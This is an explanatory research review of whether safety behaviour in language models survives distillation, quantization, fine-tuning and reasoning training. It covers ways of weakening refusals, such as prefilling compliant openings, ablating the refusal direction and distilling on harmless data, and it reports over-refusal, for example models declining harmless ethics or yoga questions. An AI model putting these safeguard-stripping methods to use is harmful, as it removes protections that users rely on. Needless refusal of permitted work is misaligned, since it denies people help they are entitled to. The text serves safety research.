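# How much safety behavior survives distillation, merging, quantization and further training of language models

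## What it means for safety behavior to survive a change to a model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Before release, a developer usually tests one saved version of those weights, called a checkpoint, to see whether it refuses dangerous requests and otherwise behaves acceptably. The people who later use the model often run different weights.

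Suppose a lab tests a chat model and publishes the weights with the test results. A hobbyist downloads the model, trains it a little further on conversations about cooking, rounds every weight to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, and uploads the result. A phone app then ships that file. The phone now runs a derived model that the lab never tested, and nobody has checked whether it still refuses what the original refused.

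This situation is common. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) notes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, that third parties often make them with a single command, and that people usually check only the copies' capability. That check can miss a loss of safety, because refusals can fall while text quality holds steady, as *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. A model can also go through many changes in a row. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 descendants of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, over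 five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's checkpoint, and the other 128 descend from two of those 18, both fine-tunes.

### The changes

Developers train a chat model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which gives it language and knowledge but doesn't teach it to refuse requests reliably. In safety post-training, developers show the model examples of good replies, or reward replies that people or other models prefer, until it refuses harmful requests.

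Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student has its own weights, so anything it learns from the teacher has to come from those outputs or probabilities.

Merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically, for instance by averaging them, usually without further training. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the models must normally be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, because the method assumes that their weights lie in the same region of weight space.

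Quantization stores weights at lower precision. A 4-bit format limits each weight to one of sixteen values, while the original might have used 16 bits per weight. This changes every weight slightly without teaching the model anything new.

Continued pretraining resumes next-token training on a large body of raw text, often from one field or language, such as medical papers or Finnish web pages. Benign fine-tuning instead trains the model further on a usually smaller set of harmless examples, such as the cooking conversations above.

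In a base-model swap, the developer applies the same safety data and training recipe to a different pretrained model, typically a newer one. No weights carry over, so safety behavior survives only to the extent that the training produces it again in the new model.

### Three properties under one name

People often use "safety" for at least three properties, and a change to a model can damage one and spare the others.

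Refusal means declining a request, usually because the result would be harmful. A model can also produce harmful content that nobody requested, such as abuse or dangerous advice in an answer about careers. A test made only of harmful requests cannot detect that failure. Honesty is separate from both, and covers whether a model's statements match what it has grounds to believe and whether it admits ignorance. A model could refuse every question about weapons and still invent the references in a school essay.

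Refusal gets most of the attention, and it is at least easy to measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most jailbreaking studies define safety as refusing harmful prompts, and that researchers increasingly question that definition.

### Three senses of survival

Refusal survives in the weakest sense if the derived model refuses at the same average rate as the original. It survives in a stricter sense if the derived model gives the same answer as the original to each prompt. In a third sense, it survives if the derived model's refusals withstand hostile prompting or later training as well as the original's did.

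An invented example shows how the average can hold while individual answers change. Both models below receive the same 1,000 harmful requests.

| | Derived model refuses | Derived model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 840 | 60 |
| Original complies | 60 | 40 |

A model and a version derived from it can both refuse 900 of 1,000 requests, a rate of 90%, and still differ on 120 of them. In that case, the derived model complies with 60 requests that the original refused and refuses 60 that the original answered. If the first 60 all concern poisons, the derived model has a serious failure on that topic that the overall refusal rate doesn't show.

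Real models do this, at least on tests of ability. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called answers "flips" if they change between right and wrong after compression while accuracy stays about the same. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the models got different questions right.

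The main safety measure in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. In the table, that is 60 of 900, or 6.7%. Prompts the original never refused cannot dilute this measure. But it ignores new refusals, so it is above zero even when answers switch in both directions with no net loss of refusals.

Even a harmless change to a model can be expected to alter some of its answers. Kaya compared 8-bit copies of three small chat models with their originals, using replies that already had a compliant opening, and found that the judged label changed on 3 to 10% of prompts with no significant change in the overall rate. Many of those replies were close to the boundary between labels, where a tiny disturbance to an early token can change the label by altering the rest of the reply. A single changed label is therefore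 weak evidence that quantization or another modification did damage, and prompt-by-prompt agreement is probably too strict a standard unless one knows how many labels a harmless modification would change.

Resistance can be poor even when the other two measures look perfect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested chat models that almost never complied with plain harmful requests. When a reply had begun in a non-refusing way, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. Two models can therefore both score zero on the ordinary test but differ greatly in how easily they can be made to produce harmful output.

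### What a low attack success rate can hide

Studies usually report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, so a lower rate is safer. The word "attack" comes from security research, and many studies use the term even when the requests contain no tricks.

A judge decides whether a reply counts as compliance. The judge can be a person, a list of stock refusal phrases or, most often now, another language model that reads the request and the reply. Chouldechova and colleagues define the judge as a function that takes a reply and a prompt and returns 0 or 1, and they distinguish it from the true standard it approximates. They argue that comparing two attack success rates makes sense only if both are valid measurements of the same quantity. A rate based on one attempt per request is a different quantity from a rate based on the worst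 of many attempts. When comparing a derived model with its original, it is safest to use the same prompts, settings and judge for both.

Even then, a low ASR has at least two possible explanations other than good safety behavior. One is that the model refuses every request, which gives it an ASR of zero. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032), which suggests that models that refuse more harmless requests are not reliably better at refusing harmful ones. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B declined 40.7% of benign prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both figures below 1%.

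The other explanation is lost competence. If a botched conversion leaves a model repeating one phrase, it won't help with dangerous requests because it can't help with any request. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) sensibly labels degenerate repetition separately, counting it as neither refusal nor harmful compliance. The refusal and harmful compliance rates can then total less than 100%, and the gap shows how often the model gave no usable answer of either kind.

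Automated judges also make mistakes, and changing the model can change those mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked several judges against 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance in some conditions, partly because a judge validated on one model's replies did worse on another's. The human labelers saw only replies that a first automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the study is much more informative about false alarms than about missed harm. Kaya's judge made the opposite error and missed many replies that a human counted as harmful. A derived model that writes in a new style may therefore appear safer or less safe than it is.

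### Shallow alignment

Changes that have nothing to do with safety can affect refusals. One common explanation comes from Qi and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of a reply. They named this shallow safety alignment.

In one simple experiment, researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, pretrained models with no safety training. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of Llama's replies and 85.4% of Gemma's harmful. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, those shares fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve nearly all of its effect by making the opening words likely.

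To see whether real chat models rely on this shortcut, the team took harmful answers and compared a chat model's next-token probabilities with those of its pretrained base at each position. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The gap was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so deep into a harmful answer the chat model was predicting text much as the base would.

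Qi and colleagues traced this to the training data. People don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts to help with something harmful and then stops, and if a model always opens with a refusal, training seldom penalizes what it would have written otherwise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change. If the base model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient for that token is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the model's raw scores respond to its weights. This bound shrinks as ε does, and later refusal tokens are already easy to predict, so training mostly changes the predictions of the early ones. In measurements on two Llama models, next-token probability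 rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5 rather than close to 1, which supports a weaker version of the theorem.

The idea suggests that if refusal depends on a few early probabilities, a modest change in the weights could shift them enough to weaken refusal in a derived model. The 2024 evidence came from small models, however, and later work has narrowed the claim. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states still distinguish harmful content deep into a reply, and do so more clearly as the reply goes on, so the effect on output is shallow but the recognition may not be. Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is not a full explanation, because a model can slide into harmful text even after a long refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence fits shallow alignment in selected models but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter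 added on top. Shallowness is also not inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models as shallowly aligned but presents a training design that moves the main difference from the opening words to a stretch of assessment before the model decides how to respond.

### The refusal direction

The second explanation concerns the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in that space that controls refusal.

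They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

The team computed one candidate for the direction r at each layer and token position they examined, and kept the one that influenced refusal most effectively on a separate set of prompts. Removing the component along r from the activations made models answer harmful requests that they had refused. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga. The effect appeared in all 13 open chat models tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters. The team scored refusal and harmfulness separately because a reply without a stock apology may be gibberish rather than a harmful answer.

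After a change, researchers can use this result to check whether the direction is still there and whether harmful requests still push activations along it. These checks are an imperfect guide, since Kaya found that 4-bit rounding can move activations along the direction without changing what the model does.

Later work has weakened the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a gradient-based search and found several independent directions, and whole cones of them, that control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found many of them quite dissimilar. But strengthening any of them had nearly the same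 effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. A single direction can therefore still be used to control how much a model refuses, even though it doesn't capture everything that underlies refusal.

Safety behavior is also somewhat entangled with honesty. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed the averaged direction from Gemma 2 9B, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, dropped from 61.1 to 52.8. The score fell only to 56.7 when they removed their own, more precisely fitted direction, which suggests that part of the larger drop came from the imprecision of the averaged direction.

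Models seem to judge whether a request is harmful separately from deciding whether to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that pushing activations along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgment that the instructions are harmless. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the two directions are close to perpendicular in the open model GPT-OSS, with a cosine of 0.16, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. A derived model that starts complying with harmful requests may therefore still recognize them as harmful and have lost only the link between that judgment and refusal.

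## Distilling a safe chat model on harmless instructions

Distillation meant to improve a small chat model can also make it much more willing to answer harmful requests. This can happen even when the student and its larger teacher have both had safety training and the training examples contain nothing harmful.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three pairs of open chat models, each with a larger teacher and a smaller student: Llama (8 billion parameters to 3 billion), Gemma (9 billion to 2 billion) and Qwen (7 billion to 3 billion). They trained the students on 11,435 examples from Dolly, a public collection of harmless instructions with written answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

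### What the student learns to match

Training lowers a single number, the loss, which here combines two measures of error:

L = (1 − α) L_CE + α L_KD, with α = 0.5

L_CE, the cross-entropy, compares the student's predictions with the written answer in the data. At each position it equals −log q, where q is the probability the student gives to the answer's next token. L_KD is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities. It equals the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Setting α to 0.5 gives the two terms equal weight.

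Suppose the written answer continues with "drums". The teacher gives "drums" a probability of 0.9 and "bongos" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then L_CE = −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, and L_KD = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23, so the loss at this position is about 0.37. Raising the student's probability for "drums" toward 0.9 lowers both terms.

Neither term depends on how the student answers a harmful request. Dolly is meant to contain no harmful requests, so training gives few chances for the teacher's refusals to appear. The student's refusals survive only if the changes to its weights happen not to affect them.

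### Results with and without the chat template

A chat template is the set of markers around each turn of a conversation that lets the model distinguish the user's words from its own. Budathoki and colleagues distilled each student once with its usual chat template and once in a plain format, with ordinary headings for the instruction and response but no special markers. They then tested all the students with the chat template, as in normal deployment. They used 1,600 requests from HarmBench and 440 from SORRY-Bench, two public collections of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

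| Student and test | Before | Distilled with chat template | Distilled in plain format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.18 | 39.75 | 29.81 |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 30.86 | 27.36 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.56 | 19.56 | 14.25 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 51.36 | 19.18 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.69 | 30.81 | 17.81 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | 40.99 | 34.93 |

With the chat template, every student became less safe on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the test. Llama's compliance rate more than tripled on HarmBench but rose by only 4 points on SORRY-Bench, while Gemma showed the reverse pattern. On AdvBench, an older and easier set, no student complied with more than 6% of requests. A developer who ran only one of these tests could easily have missed the loss of safety.

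The students got better at the task. Llama's average ROUGE-L score on four instruction-following sets rose from 19.84 to 29.03 with the chat template, and to 24.75 in the plain format. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference answer, so part of the gain may come from the students picking up Dolly's style of answering. On one of the four sets, Vicuna, the score fell for all three students after distillation with the chat template.

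Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the students on Dolly's written answers without a teacher, which helps show how much of the safety loss comes from distillation itself. Some of these results appear to mix fractions with percentages, but the SORRY-Bench figures for the chat template are consistent throughout the paper. On that test, the fine-tuned students scored 53.18% (Gemma), 41.67% (Qwen) and 28.71% (Llama), while the distilled students scored 51.36%, 40.99% and 30.86%. For Gemma and Qwen, fine-tuning on harmless chats did about as much damage without a teacher as with one. Llama was the exception on HarmBench, where it scored 22.50% after plain fine-tuning and 39.75% after distillation.

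The teachers may not have been very safe either. They began as safety-trained chat models, but an appendix describes them as fine-tuned, and their instruction-following scores are much higher than those of the original models. The Qwen teacher complied with 38.75% of SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than its student did before distillation. Fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter Gemma with the chat template raised its compliance rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.05% to 46.36%. If the Gemma teacher went through similar training, its student was copying a model that had already lost much of its safety. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a student would learn from a teacher that was still safe.

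### Does the student's template cause the loss?

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main factor, based on runs in which the student and the teacher saw the same examples in different formats. These are the attack success rates from those runs, in percent.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | | 12.18 | 16.04 |
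| Chat | Chat | 39.75 | 51.36 |
| Chat | Plain | 13.44 | 18.33 |
| Plain | Chat | 11.44 | 16.90 |
| Plain | Plain | 29.81 | 19.18 |

The results don't support that conclusion. If the student's template were the main cause, a student with the chat template should lose most of its safety whatever format the teacher was given. But when the teacher was given plain text, both students ended within 2.3 points of where they started. Swapping the two formats changed the rates by 1 to 2 points, and the paper gives no error bars for these runs. Among runs with chat formatting, large losses appear only when student and teacher both use the chat template, as the paper states a few sentences later. Using plain text for both also seriously reduced Llama's safety on HarmBench.

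It isn't clear why a mismatch should protect the student. The mismatched students may simply have learned less of everything, and the paper reports no instruction-following scores for them that could rule this out. Gemma's result is also puzzling. The cross-entropy term doesn't involve the teacher, and training on that term alone with the chat template raised Gemma's rate to 53.18%. The term still had half the weight in the mismatched run, yet Gemma's rate barely moved. The teacher's probabilities must therefore have limited the increase somehow, perhaps in a useful way or perhaps only by interfering with training.

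A teacher with random probabilities would be a good control here. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that random controls often match or beat the accuracy gains credited to distillation. If a random teacher also kept Gemma's rate low, the protection would not come from templates.

Llama's 29.81% in the plain format also looks fragile. The team repeated the distillation with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each disagreement by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. Llama's HarmBench rate then stayed at 12.56%, close to the original. The damage with the chat template held up much better under this change, at 26.63% for Llama on HarmBench and 41.29% for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. I would therefore trust the finding that matched chat formatting is harmful more than any explanation of the plain-format result. (A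 half-and-half mix of formats gave Llama 23.06%, lower than the all-plain run, although the text says that mixing never improves on plain formatting.)

Gemma still lost much of its safety behavior with mixing. With half the examples in the chat template, its SORRY-Bench rate reached 38.94%, about two thirds of the way to the full loss.

### Plain training moves some of the damage elsewhere

Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling in the plain format and deploying with the chat template. But when they put the harmful requests in the plain format in further tests, the students distilled in that format had lost a good deal of safety. On SORRY-Bench, where a higher percentage means less safety, Gemma went from 19.92% to 40.99%, Llama from 35.15% to 50.61% and Qwen from 44.92% to 57.65%. Qwen did worse than its counterpart distilled with the chat template, which reached 54.09%.

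So plain training preserves refusals mostly in the chat format, which is the format the standard test uses. That may be enough for a company that controls every prompt its model receives. It is much less reassuring for downloadable weights, because an app developer who omits the chat template or gets it wrong would run the model in the format where it lost its refusals.

Measurements of the refusal direction also give only partial evidence of the damage. The cosine similarity between each student's direction before and after distillation was 0.97 to 0.99 with plain training and 0.53 to 0.75 with the chat template. This fits the main results, but all the measurements used chat-formatted prompts, so they don't capture the damage in the plain format. Llama is a counterexample even within the chat format. After plain training, its direction was nearly unchanged and separated harmful from harmless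 prompts slightly better than before, but its HarmBench rate had more than doubled. The harmless prompts also came from Dolly, so some of the apparent rotation may reflect what the students learned about the training data.

On 40 harmful requests, adding the original refusal direction to the students distilled in the plain format cut their attack success rates from 7.5–15% to 0–5%. Removing the direction from the Gemma and Qwen students distilled with the chat template raised their rates from 25% to 62.5% and from 20% to 55%, respectively. Those students were evidently still using the direction when they refused, although the mechanism had weakened.

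### Training on a teacher's refusals

Dolly contains no refusals, so an obvious remedy is to add some. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three chat models safer this way. They sent about 28,000 unsafe or sensitive prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained the three models on its answers. The models learned only from the text, because OpenAI doesn't expose o1-mini's full probabilities. The team then tested them on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge.

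The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts, fewer than any student. The table shows the students' rates in percent, with one run for each trained version.

| Student | Before | Trained on all of the teacher's answers | Trained on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Repeated runs with all the answers gave a mean rate of 19.73% for Gemma and 8.62% for Qwen, both clearly worse than before. Llama's change was not statistically significant, and three of its four runs were slightly below the starting rate. In those three runs, its share of safe answers also fell, from 77% to about 71%, because more replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar rate of 19.8%. Larger models also got worse, with Gemma-3-12B going from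 4.76% to 11.6% and Llama-2-13B from 3.17% to 11.6%.

Copying a safer model's supposed refusals made the student less safe, perhaps because many of them weren't refusals. Zhang and colleagues had another model sort the answers, and it labeled only 57.2% as simple refusals. It labeled another 33.1% as "boundary answers", which discuss a sensitive subject at length without saying anything harmful. The remaining 9.7% fit neither label and included irrelevant replies and outright compliance.

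A capable teacher can presumably write a boundary answer because it can assess how much is safe to say. The student is trained only on the resulting text, so after thousands of such examples it may learn to answer sensitive prompts with long, informative discussions without learning where the teacher would have stopped. Shallow alignment would make this worse, because a boundary answer usually begins like an ordinary helpful reply, and training on it makes a refusal less likely in the first few tokens. Long answers also contain more tokens than one-sentence refusals, so they can influence the student more than their share of the examples suggests.

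When trained on the simple refusals alone (last column of the table), Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, and Gemma lost about half as much safety as it had with the unfiltered set. This is decent evidence that the content of the answers matters, but the filtered set was also smaller, and the filter removed answers that fitted neither label as well as the boundary ones. The team didn't measure over-refusal, and a model trained only on 16,000 refusals might well start declining harmless requests. The filtered Llama can't have been refusing everything, because it still solved 61% of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

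Zhang and colleagues offer two further explanations. One is that distillation amplifies a teacher's weaknesses, so that a 3.1% failure rate in the teacher grows in the student. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* gives this some support, since it found that students pick up a teacher's errors disproportionately. But the multilingual study doesn't check whether the students failed on the same prompts as the teacher, as they would if distillation had amplified its weaknesses.

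The other possible explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases older abilities. All three students got worse at mathematics, with Llama falling from 70.43% to 62.62% on GSM8K. But I doubt that forgetting explains much of the safety loss. Mathematics scores fell by 5 to 8 points in every model, while safety losses ranged from nothing to almost 15 points. With the filtered data, Llama and Qwen were still worse at mathematics but had become safer.

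Changes in competence also make the results harder to interpret in languages that the training data left out. Before training, 87% of Qwen's replies in Swahili were unusable. After training, more of them made sense and more were unsafe. Some of the apparent loss of safety in Swahili comes from Qwen learning enough of the language to say something harmful.

Other training methods may pass on refusals with fewer side effects. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own replies and the teacher scores each token. *SafeSteer* (2026) used this method with a teacher pushed so strongly toward refusal that it declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learned safer behavior without picking up that over-refusal. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses the same method with a teacher that learned safe behavior during pretraining.

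### Do copies of commercial models keep their safeguards?

These experiments bear on a political dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said that American companies build safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development and cyberattacks, and that models distilled this way "are unlikely to retain those safeguards". The statement reports no test of any distilled model.

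The prediction is plausible, but "retain" doesn't fit every case. Budathoki's and Zhang's student models had already learned to refuse, and further training weakened that. A lab's own pretrained model, by contrast, has no refusals to lose. It will learn to refuse only if the teacher's answers contain enough refusals or the lab adds its own safety training. Anthropic says the labs mainly wanted coding, tool use and reasoning. Answers of that kind would contain few refusals. Some of a commercial model's protection also comes from separate filters, which a student can't inherit by imitating the model's text.

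The closest experiment to this situation used a medical model as the teacher. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a Llama-3-8B model, which they describe as the base version, on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B. The trained model gave unsafe replies to 86% of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 46% before training and 66% for the teacher. This shows that training on harmless answers can make a student less safe, but with so few prompts and such an unsafe teacher, it provides little evidence about distilling a model that refuses reliably.

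There is some evidence that students trained on a teacher's text inherit little of its tendency to refuse particular subjects. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused almost every time a planted trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behavior, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more. Customers of a commercial model normally get only text. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a similar result from CTGT, a San Francisco company. CTGT distilled a finance model from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refuses questions about Chinese politics or slants its answers, and the student did not inherit that censorship. CTGT tested only one pair of models, on 152 pairs of prompts, and didn't test refusals of dangerous requests.

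Harmless text can still transmit behavior related to safety. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained students on correct answers to ordinary academic questions. The students often shifted toward their teacher's willingness to risk harming people in simulated business decisions. The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on the students' compliance on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, but the teachers hardly differed on those two tests, so there was little difference in refusals for the students to inherit.

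Evaluators have directly tested models from the accused labs, but none of the tests isolates the effect of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Kimi K3 in July 2026. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

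That is what one would expect from Anthropic's statement, but other explanations fit equally well. The evaluators had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the test results can't be used to compare refusals. A lab can also end up with weak safeguards by putting little work into them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from a Chinese developer that Anthropic's statement does not name, allows help with exploit development and blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do.

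The three labs' models also differ considerably in how safely they respond. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing, ran about 300 prompts on each of several models. It rated more than 99% of MiniMax M2's replies as safe, the same as for Claude 4.5, compared with 94% for DeepSeek V3.2 Exp and 81% for Kimi K2. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax made more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't say which released models came out of the three campaigns, so we can't use these scores to refute its prediction. Still, they show that a lab accused of heavy distillation can release a model that does well on an ordinary safety test, presumably because the lab did its own safety training.

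ASIS International reports that a White House memo from April 2026 made a separate claim, that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols. None of the experiments here concerns intent. To test Anthropic's prediction, a researcher would need to train one copy of a pretrained model on a commercial model's answers and another on comparable answers from elsewhere, give both the same safety training, and compare their refusals. The tests of released models can't substitute for this because they don't separate the effect of the teacher's answers from that of the lab's own choices.

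A teacher's filters might limit what a student can do, even if the student never learns to refuse. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploit development, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters block advanced exploit requests, which would have left few such answers to copy. This is speculation about one model, and a lab could acquire the missing skills in other ways.

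## Turning chat models into reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Developers often make one by training an existing chat model further on mathematics, code and logic problems. Like the harmless instructions in the last section, these problems give the model little practice in refusing. The model also learns a new way of answering, which its earlier safety training may not cover.

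*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) compares ten open reasoning models with five ordinary chat models of the same families and sizes. It groups the reasoning models by training method. The three s1.1 models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, which teaches a model to imitate written-out solutions. DeepScaleR (1.5 billion) and two Qwen3 models (4 billion each) were trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The distillation group contains four models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

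These routes overlap, because fine-tuning on a teacher's traces is a form of distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned its students on 800,000 examples, as Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. The s1.1 models also learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, but from only about 1,000. A difference between these two groups may therefore come from the amount or mix of data.

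### Results by route

Kini and colleagues scored only final answers, so harmful text in a reasoning trace didn't count. To measure toxicity, they had each model continue 1,200 unfinished, offensive texts and used Perspective API, an automated service, to rate the continuations. The toxicity score is the average rating out of 100, so 17.72 doesn't mean that 17.72% of continuations were toxic.

The privacy test put personal details such as email addresses in the prompt and then asked for one of them. In the version below, the prompt also gave three examples of declining to answer such a question. In the ethics test, the model had to label an everyday action, such as telling a scared little brother that the dentist will hurt, "wrong" or "not wrong". The audit also covered stereotyping and whether the model abstained on questions about recent news.

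| Measure (%) | Five originals | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompts | 17.72 | 20.28 | 31.37 | 41.93 |
| Change from own originals | | +0.3 | +21.7 | +18.0 |
| Privacy leaks, protective examples | 22.36 | 5.12 | 13.98 | 82.72 |
| Change from own originals | | −22.8 | −0.1 | +51.1 |
| Refusal of harmless ethics questions | 0.52 | 32.00 | 15.77 | 82.73 |
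| Change from own originals | | +31.4 | +15.8 | +82.2 |

The column of originals averages all five chat models, but no route used all five. The rows of changes therefore compare each group only with its own originals, in percentage points. By this measure, toxicity rises most in the reinforcement learning group, because two of its three models have an original with an unusually low toxicity score of 8.55.

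Average toxicity changed little after distillation because large changes in individual models offset each other. Distillation raised the toxicity score from 11.93 to 23.29 for the smallest Qwen model and from 8.14 to 19.65 for the Llama model, but lowered it from 32.59 to 15.72 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The four original models ranged from 8 to 33 and the four students from 15 to 24, so the training data seems to have largely set a new level. The Llama student was also much easier to provoke, scoring 50.06 when the system prompt asked for offensive text, compared with 8.08 for its original.

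Distillation appears to improve privacy when the prompt includes protective examples, since explicit refusals rose from 70% to 86%. The evidence is weaker when the examples show a model disclosing details. Leaks then fell from about 97% to 50%, but the distilled models refused only about 15% of the time. In roughly a third of cases, they neither leaked the detail nor refused, so part of the gain may come from wrong or unusable answers.

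Some of the damage in the fine-tuning group also looks like lost competence. The smallest s1.1 model "refused" 100% of the short ethics questions, but 0% when the prompt included five worked examples. Examples would be unlikely to remove a real objection to the questions, so the model was probably failing to give its verdict in the required form. Its toxicity score also barely changed with instructions. It was 40 with a neutral system prompt, 41 with one that forbade toxic text and 43 with one that asked for it. This model was slightly worse at mathematics than the original model, so it is a poor example of what people gain or lose by adding reasoning. The two larger s1.1 models kept declining ethics questions even with worked examples, so the formatting explanation fits them less well.

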